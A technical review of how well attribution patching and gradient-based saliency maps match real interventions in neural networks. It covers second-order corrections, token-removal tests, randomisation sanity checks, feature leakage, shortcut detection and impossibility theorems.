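Measuring the effects by intervention takes a separate forward pass for every component on every prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each component's gradient by its δ. Gradient times input is the same calculation with zero as the replacement value and the sign reversed.

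A Taylor expansion gives the error of the estimate:

Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M, so δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Φ is everything of higher order, and for small patches it shrinks with the cube of δ's length. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the first omitted term as a warning. Their reliability score is

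R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(a) · δ|).

A high R is bad, despite the score's name. The estimate is probably sound when R is far below 1, but when R is near 1, the omitted curvature is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign.

### A saturated attention weight

The expansion can fail badly inside attention. If a patch changes a single key, the attention weight of that position is a sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the position's score minus the log-sum-exp of the other scores. If z is 6 on the first prompt and −6 on the contrasting one, the weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995.

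The slope at z = 6 is s(1 − s) = 0.00247 and δ is −12, so attribution patching predicts a change of only −0.030, although the position actually loses nearly all its attention.

The second derivative at z = 6 is s(1 − s)(1 − 2s) = −0.00245. Half of that times 144 is −0.177, so R = 0.177/0.030, or about 6. That is a clear warning, but adding the second-order term only brings the estimate to −0.206, a fifth of the true change. The curve is so flat at z = 6 that its first two derivatives there are a poor guide to the drop in the middle.

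To handle large patches, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps, recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each step, and add up the results.

| Estimate of the change in attention weight | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.030 |
| One second-order step | −0.206 |
| Two second-order steps | −1.559 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.991 |
| Exact | −0.995 |

Two steps overshoot because the second starts at z = 0, where the curve is steepest, and uses that slope for the whole step. Five steps come very close, partly by luck. Individual steps are off by up to 0.17, but their errors nearly cancel because the curve is symmetric.

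### Missed components and a weak fit

Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the softmax exactly. For each patched query or key, they recalculate the attention weights and use the gradient only from the weights onward. In the example, they would multiply the weight's gradient by −0.995 instead of −0.030. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. When they compared true and estimated rankings in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, many of the important components that attribution patching had ranked far too low were queries and keys. For the attention components they plotted, most of the improvement came from computing the softmax exactly.

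They also found components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a tenth, the total becomes 0.01 and the neuron seems ten times less important than it is. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute scores. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the score reflects the direct effect. This requires one extra backward pass for every layer in the model. Kramár and colleagues call the version with both fixes AtP\*.

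Both failures give low scores to components that matter. The opposite error, a high score for a component that does little, is easy to catch because the researcher can patch the top-scoring components one by one. Kramár and colleagues include this check in their procedure, then patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on what the scores have missed.

An earlier test found a much looser fit between the two kinds of patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections of a small model that completes Python docstrings. Attribution scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. They took the slope to mean that attribution patching overstates effects about twofold. But an R² of 0.27 is a correlation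 of 0.52, which would give a slope of 0.52 even if the scores and the true effects had equal spread. The outliers are better evidence of overstatement. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the outliers' activations from one value to the other, the output curve flattened out, so the gradient at the starting value overestimated the full effect.

On two of three tasks, attribution patching was better than a slower method based on real patching at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. A rough score can be good enough for sorting connections into important and unimportant, but a training penalty also uses the size and sign of each score, so it needs more accurate scores.

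### Curvature from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang argue that repairing particular operations, as AtP\* does, cannot be enough, because most of the error comes from how the whole downstream network responds to a patch. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function f with the curvature of the output as a function of that neuron's input z. The network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with ½f″(z)δ² left errors above 750 per cent, far worse than making no correction.

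Scale may explain some of that failure. By the chain rule, f″(z) should be multiplied by the gradient from the neuron to the output, but the formula they tested omits this factor. Their other measurements suggest that the activation function also matters a good deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2 per cent for neurons patched before the activation function and 4.3 per cent for neurons patched after it. Only the later layers can cause the 4.3 per cent error, so the activation function seems to cause most of the 35.2 per cent error. The claim about the downstream network is stronger for attention heads, whose outputs go directly into the residual stream.

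The correction doesn't depend on where the curvature comes from. Writing out H would be impossible for a large model, but computing Hδ takes only a second backward pass. The program computes the gradient g, differentiates the scalar g · δ to get Hδ, and takes the dot product of Hδ and δ. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching.

When one product covers all components at once, the entry for component i includes an interaction term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every other component j, whereas patching i alone involves only δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ. Zhang and Wang define their correction by the component's own term, but they say it takes little compute because all the corrections can be read off one joint product. Isolating each component exactly requires a separate product for each.

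The tests covered attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table covers three tasks: indirect object identification (the Mary and John prompts), factual completion, and "greater-than". In the greater-than task, the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time from its original value to its patched value.

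| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
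| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

Five steps remove most of the error on indirect objects in four of the five models. On factual completion, where one token in the prompt is replaced with a random one, they remove very little. The error stays between 40 and 57 per cent in the three models shown, and integrated gradients does no better. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error because the patches are too large for the expansion, as in the sigmoid example.

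Five steps take about as much compute as integrated gradients with ten points, and the two are statistically tied on seven of the nine tasks where Zhang and Wang ran both. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B. A single second-order step took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the four larger-model tasks.

The reliability score, R, can reduce computation by showing which components to correct. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting only components with R of at least 0.1 achieved 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting them all, with 28 per cent of the computation. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

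### The dispute over local fixes

GIM, the modified gradient of Edin and colleagues, did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them. But in the same paper, on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error from 4.4 to 2.6 per cent for attention heads and from 35.2 to 31.4 per cent for neurons. AtP\* reached 2.9 and 33.8 per cent, and a single second-order step reached 1.0 and 11.7 per cent. The median covers all components, most of which have small effects, while the main measure covers only the five largest. GIM may therefore make typical scores more accurate while distorting the largest ones.

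One reason to expect this is that GIM raises the scores of components that can substitute for one another, and those higher scores count as errors in a test that patches one head at a time.

GIM does better on the circuit benchmark that Edin and colleagues used, where many connections change at once. Zhang and Wang ran their five-step method on six of the same settings. The two groups' results for a shared baseline differ by less than 0.1, so their scores (higher is better) are roughly comparable.

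| Task and model | Five second-order steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| ARC, easy, Gemma-2 2B | 1.94 | 2.36 |

If the goal is to train a model to stop using one particular head, the relevant test is to compare gradients with single patches, and the second-order method does better on it. If several heads can do the same job and the goal is to stop the model from doing that job at all, the relevant test is to patch those heads together, and GIM does better.

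### When gradients and patches nearly agree

Practitioners often find that the plain gradient is good enough. Zhang and Wang cite practical guides reporting that patching behaves almost linearly in many cases, and some of their own results support this. The median error for attention heads was between 4 and 8 per cent in four models. They also tested sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions in the residual stream found by a separately trained network, ideally one per concept. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was above 0.999.

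Averages of this kind can hide serious errors in the few components that matter. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Agreement in one model is also weak evidence of agreement in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between them was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect when the contrasting instruction changed a direction than for any other type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

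A few real patches can expose such problems and sometimes correct them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many neurons share a sign. They patch a small sample spread evenly over high and low scores, take the median error and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the rest of their 256 patches per layer on the highest-scoring neurons. In Gemma-2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the remaining error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons. In Qwen3-32B it was 14 to 18 per cent lower.

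The sample has to be representative. Estimating the shift from the highest-scoring neurons instead raised the error in eight of nine settings. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was even riskier. It cut the error of average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion but raised it by 52 per cent on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Removing tokens from language models

The usual experiment for input tokens is to delete the highest-scoring tokens or keep only those. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, did both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting embeddings to zero. Their total score is the average probability of the right answer when only the top tokens are kept, minus the average when they are deleted. Their method, LTP, sends the answer's unembedding vector backward through a network with frozen factors, much as relevance propagation does.

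| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient is about as informative as random numbers here, and gradient times input is clearly better than random on only one dataset. Gradients do far better on internal components of the same model. In a similar test on attention heads and neurons, attribution patching scored 81.4 on factual completion, compared with 27.3 for the plain gradient and 7.8 for random scores. A poor token map therefore doesn't show that gradients at inner layers are equally poor.

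In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) built their test around a comparison with random tokens. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, measured how much of the prediction survived, and counted how often this beat 50 random sets of the same size. They tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, which gave 56 combinations. When they deleted the other 80 per cent of tokens, 18 combinations beat the random sets less than half the time. Fourteen of those used gradients, which is half of all the gradient combinations. Several were just under half, at 48 or 49 per cent, but GPT-2's gradient scores beat the random sets only 29.5 per cent of the time on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In the failures they examined, the gradient scores were high for function words at the start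 of the sentence.

The result also depends on how the experimenter removes a token. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test, replacing tokens with ones from other examples instead of deleting them. On the same inference dataset with Llama-3.2, attention's win rate dropped from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent while the gradient's barely changed, from 83.7 to 83.4, so attention went from slightly ahead to far behind. The change of procedure moved five of the 28 attention combinations across the 55 per cent threshold that they treat as positive evidence. They found no correlation between a map's win rate and its overlap with the words that people had marked as reasons, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about human labels.

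Soft-NS and Soft-NC have a more basic flaw, which Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. A method can raise its results just by giving every token a higher score, because both tests treat each token's score as a probability. Soft-NS keeps tokens with that probability and measures how well the prediction survives, while Soft-NC removes them with that probability and measures how far the prediction shifts. On film reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and came second of eight methods on Soft-NS, with 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089.

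Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. Random scores then ranked last on Soft-NS, averaged over five datasets, for both models tested. On Soft-NC, random scores still did slightly better than gradient times input for one of the models. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text was kept, so even the corrected test gives little support for treating the few highest-scoring words as the reasons for the model's output.

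This weakens the evidence for a method that also uses second derivatives. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score token i as

Mᵢ (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ).

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention flow that reaches the predicted position. Sᵢ uses random directions to estimate the size of the Hessian for that token's embedding. Iᵢ is the shift in the predicted distribution when the token is masked. Unlike the correction for attribution patching, Sᵢ has no sign and doesn't refer to any particular replacement. Iᵢ is itself an intervention and needs a forward pass for each token.

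On a test of long-range word associations with GPT-J 6B, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC and integrated gradients scored 1.87. With Llama-3.1 70B, the scores were 9.9 and 0.13. These are the uncorrected measures, so some of HETA's lead could come from higher attribution scores overall. The scales are also unclear. Soft-NS as Huang and Chan define it lies between 0 and 1, but HETA's results include values from −0.22 to 2.60. Another measure normalises the total attribution to 1, then subtracts the attribution on an irrelevant passage from the attribution on the relevant one. It can't exceed 1, but HETA's reported scores run from 4.25 to 5.10.

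HETA also takes a lot of computation. Pramanik and colleagues approximate the Hessian within windows of 512 tokens, and for the 70-billion-parameter model they compute it only in the last six layers. Their ablations suggest that all three parts of the method help, but the ablations rely on the same measures. For now, HETA's reported results are a poor reason to prefer it.

### The order of checks before training

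The saturated attention weight shows that a penalty on an unchecked score can fall while the model depends on a position as much as before. Suppose training raises z on the first prompt from 6 to 8 and leaves the contrasting value at −6. The gradient's estimate shrinks from −0.030 to −0.005, which lowers the penalty, but the true effect of the patch grows slightly, from −0.995 to −0.997.

The experiments above suggest the following order, from cheap checks to expensive ones.

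1. Choose the output number and the replacement value, and make sure that the gradient isn't zero by construction. Syed and colleagues warn that this happens when the output number is the divergence from the model's own unpatched prediction.
2. Compute the gradient scores and patch the highest-scoring components or tokens for real. This finds scores that are too high.
3. Patch a random sample from the whole range of scores, and compare signs and sizes as well as ranks. This finds components that the gradient has missed. A sample of 32 to 64 per layer was enough for Zhang, Zheng and Wang's correction.
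4. Where the sample shows large errors, use the reliability score to locate more of them. Recompute the softmax for queries and keys, try several second-order steps elsewhere, and compare the corrected scores with the real patches again, since a single step can make them worse.
5. If the penalty will act on several components that can replace one another, patch them together.
6. For tokens, compare the scores with random sets of the same size, using both deletion and replacement.
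7. Repeat the comparison on new prompts, and again during training, because a score that was accurate for the original weights may not be accurate for the new ones.

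## Ways gradient saliency maps have failed to explain models

Comparing saliency scores with the results of interventions takes time, and many people who use saliency maps only look at them. A map that outlines a bird seems to explain why a classifier labeled the image "bird". Since 2018, researchers have found several cases where a map looks convincing although the network has learned nothing or relies on something other than what the map highlights. These failures have different causes, and training can remove only some of them.

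### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are removed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input, and compared the maps with the originals after each stage. They did the same with small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

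The plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, a coarse map that weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided Backprop did not change at any stage. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which produces cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, the product of GradCAM and Guided Backprop, did not change either.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers in stages, starting from the top. The maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several stages, and the absolute values of their scores stayed similar to those in the original map. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

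When a saliency map multiplies the gradient by the input, the digit's outline in the map comes from the input. For example, a strip of five pixels from a digit image might be (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), where 0 is background. If the trained network's gradient is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4, 0.1), the products are (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4, 0). If a random network's gradient is (−0.1, 0.6, −0.3, 0.7, 0.2), they are (0, 0, −0.3, 0.7, 0). A heatmap of absolute values highlights the same two pixels in both cases, although the signs are opposite.

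Convolution can also produce outlines in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes where the image has an edge, so the saliency map shows edges even when the network is untrained.

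In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their plain gradients differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backprop still assigned positive relevance to most of a digit, and the digit's shape was still obvious in gradient times input and integrated gradients.

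### Disputes over the randomisation test

Some of the failures depended on how the experimenters processed the maps. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, found that their method passes the randomization check if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports that all methods that leave the gradient unmodified during backpropagation were sensitive to random weights.

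Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit too. Similar maps from the two networks therefore reveal little about the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps.

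They built tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digit images, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each to 99 per cent accuracy. In a third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided Backprop's maps now differed clearly from those of a random network. In the second and third tasks, both Guided Backprop's maps and the plain gradient's maps highlighted the right object.

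Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop. But their evidence is mostly example maps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. And although Guided Backprop passed on an artificial task, a user still couldn't use it to tell a trained network from a random one on ordinary photographs.

Binder and colleagues found a problem in the scoring. One of the measures of similarity between maps A and B is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

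(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero and therefore a similarity close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would pass. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's apparent sensitivity may be nothing more than noise.

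Randomising weights also changes a network less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of an image, no set of weights above them can make the output respond to it. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that random weights let the smaller activations outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones is about 3 per cent at most. Binder and colleagues also randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier whose skip connections carry activations past each block of layers. The 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values, and the saliency map barely changed, as it should if it is faithful.

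They also ranked methods by an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers, blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 images and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. Several of these researchers helped develop relevance propagation, and they admit that blurred images are also unnatural inputs, so the occlusion ranking doesn't establish which maps are best. They recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check, where a failure is informative if the output has changed a lot and the map has not, but a pass is weak evidence because noise also passes.

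### One function added to every logit

The plain gradient passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but it has a defect that those tests can't detect. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function of the input, g(x), to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds ∇g(x), which can be anything, to every logit's gradient.

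A classifier with two inputs and two classes might have logits 2x₁ and 0. The probability of the first class is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x₁)), so x₂ has no effect on it. Adding 5x₂ to both logits gives the following results at x = (0.5, 1).

| | Original logits | 5x₂ added to both |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 and 0 | 6 and 5 |
| Probability of the first class | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
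| Gradient of the second logit | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of the first class's log-probability | (0.538, 0) | (0.538, 0) |

A map of the first logit in the altered classifier would show x₂ as the more important input, even though changing x₂ cannot change any prediction. Setting x₂ to zero would seem to confirm the map, because it lowers the first logit from 6 to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy when testing maps by removing pixels.

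The gradient of the log-probability escapes because the average that it subtracts also contains ∇g:

∇z_c + ∇g − Σₖ pₖ(∇zₖ + ∇g) = ∇z_c − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ,

since the probabilities pₖ sum to one. The difference between the two logits escapes too, with a gradient of (2, 0) in both columns.

Both quantities can also be manipulated in a second way, which Srinivas and Fleuret describe for the loss. Adding a small, fast wave such as 0.001 sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. The original and altered classifiers would make almost the same predictions but have very different gradients. Unlike shifting the logits, this manipulation requires a very rough function, so training for smoothness can limit it.

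### Gradients as a model of the images

Ordinary training minimises a loss that depends only on the probabilities, so the loss does nothing to keep g small or sensible. Yet the gradient maps of real classifiers often trace objects. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this structure comes from a model of the images hidden inside the classifier. If all classes are equally common, one can read the logits as defining a probability density over images x for each class i:

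p(x | i) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / constant.

The constant doesn't depend on x, so the gradient of log p(x | i) is exactly ∇zᵢ(x). The logit gradient therefore points towards images that are more typical of class i under this implicit density. Adding g to every logit changes which images are typical under the density but doesn't change the classification. A clean map would mean that the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images, which is different from how the classifier separates the classes.

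To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and made the implicit density better or worse. For the better version they used score matching, which fits the gradient of a log-density to data without computing the constant. It minimises the average of

trace(∇²zᵢ) + ½‖∇zᵢ‖²,

where the trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel. They estimated this sum by adding random noise to the image and measuring the change in the logit, which takes one extra forward pass. For the worse version, they pushed the trace up to a fixed limit. They also trained a network with a simple penalty on the size of the gradient.

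A test of the densities started from random inputs, changed them step by step to raise a class's logit, and checked whether a separate classifier recognised the class in the results.

| Training | Accuracy on test images (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Score matching reversed | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6 | 80.1 |

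Networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty had cleaner saliency maps that were better at finding pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy. The reversed version did worst on both measures.

These results support the density account but don't isolate it, because each of these changes to training also alters the network's smoothness. Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why the simple penalty produced the most recognisable images even though it doesn't target a density. In a more telling experiment, they used each network's maps to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's inputs, and the maps from the two smoother networks worked better than the standard network's own. A map that describes another network better than that network's own gradient does must contain a good deal of information about the images in general. Srinivas and Fleuret advise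 against using logit gradients for interpretation unless it is unavoidable, and then only with networks trained in one of these two ways.

### Gradients that highlight the wrong half of an image

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with larger gradients are more useful for the task. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two copies of the dataset, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels. They then trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. Random rankings would give an average difference of zero.

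The difference was positive for a simple network on house-number photographs, but for one on clothing it was no better than with random rankings. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

Adversarial training reversed this result. In this training, an algorithm slightly changes each training image to cause an error, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. After this training, the difference was positive on all four datasets and grew with the size of the changes allowed.

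These experiments measure what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image the network used. Each image has two halves, stacked in random order. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

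Even so, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both halves of the image. Shah and colleagues suspected that information was leaking in from other images, because the digit could be in either half. They call this effect feature leakage. When they fixed the digit at the top in every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

They also proved that it occurs in a simplified setting. An input consists of d blocks, and one block from the first half, chosen at random, contains the signal. The others contain only weak noise. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width has a solution that separates the classes by the widest possible margin and whose loss gradient has the same size in every block that could contain the signal and is zero in the rest. An experiment with ten blocks of one number each and 10,000 hidden units matched the theorem.

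A gradient can highlight inputs that contain no signal. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, and only x₃ is nonzero. The gradient is 1 for all five inputs, because a signal in any of them would change the output. The gradient correctly describes where a signal would matter, but a reader wants to know where the signal is. Multiplying the gradient by the input solves the problem here because the other inputs are zero, but it doesn't work in BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant half of the image also contains bright pixels.

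Adversarially trained networks had the same accuracy on BlockMNIST, but their gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues do not settle why. One possibility is that an attacker can exploit any sensitivity to the irrelevant half of the image, so adversarial training removes that sensitivity. If so, the cleaner map reflects a real change in the network.

### Shortcuts that the user did not suspect

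In all these experiments, someone knew what the map ought to show. The task is harder for a developer who receives a trained model and wants to find out whether it uses a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, simulated this situation with hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in a single class as the shortcut.

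A network was confirmed to have learned the shortcut, and counted as a shortcut model, if adding the shortcut to images it had assigned to other classes switched more than 85 per cent of them to the planted class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10 per cent for each of the three shortcuts.

They then compared the maps using SSIM, where 0.2 to 0.4 indicates weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These results are for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

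| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the image with random noise added. The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag if the user happens to examine a tagged image. The second row is nearly as high, so the maps also highlight the tag for a model that doesn't use it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. With a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

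The third row simulates a user who has only untagged images. High similarity would mean that nothing looks wrong, as is clearly the case for Guided Backprop. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that the other methods give no warning either, although those methods have low scores. A low score shows only that the two maps differ. A developer usually has no normal model to compare with, and noise alone can lower SSIM, as Binder and colleagues later pointed out.

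In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user specifies with example images, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

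| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the shortcut model. SmoothGrad helped somewhat, lowering the model's rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is a neutral answer. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group gave a median rating below the midpoint. A faithful map can reveal a hospital token to a radiologist only if the radiologist looks at a scan that contains the token, views the map for the class associated with it, and takes the highlight seriously.

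### Impossibility theorems and their assumptions

Better methods might overcome some of these problems, but two theorems limit what any method of a certain kind can achieve. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) covers methods that are both complete and linear, as integrated gradients is. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave one way near an input and another way further off.

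Under these assumptions, knowing a feature's score reveals nothing about how the model responds to small changes in that feature. For any score and any local behaviour, some model has both. A case with one input makes this concrete. Take the baseline 0, the input 1 and two functions:

S₀(x) = ReLU(x) and S₁(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

S₀ and S₁ are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so integrated gradients gives both an attribution of 1. But at x = 1, S₀ has a slope of 1, while S₁ has passed its peak and has a slope of −1. If the output were a credit score, an applicant trying to improve it would need to raise x under the first model and lower it under the second. A test that uses only the attribution can do no better than chance at telling the two models apart.

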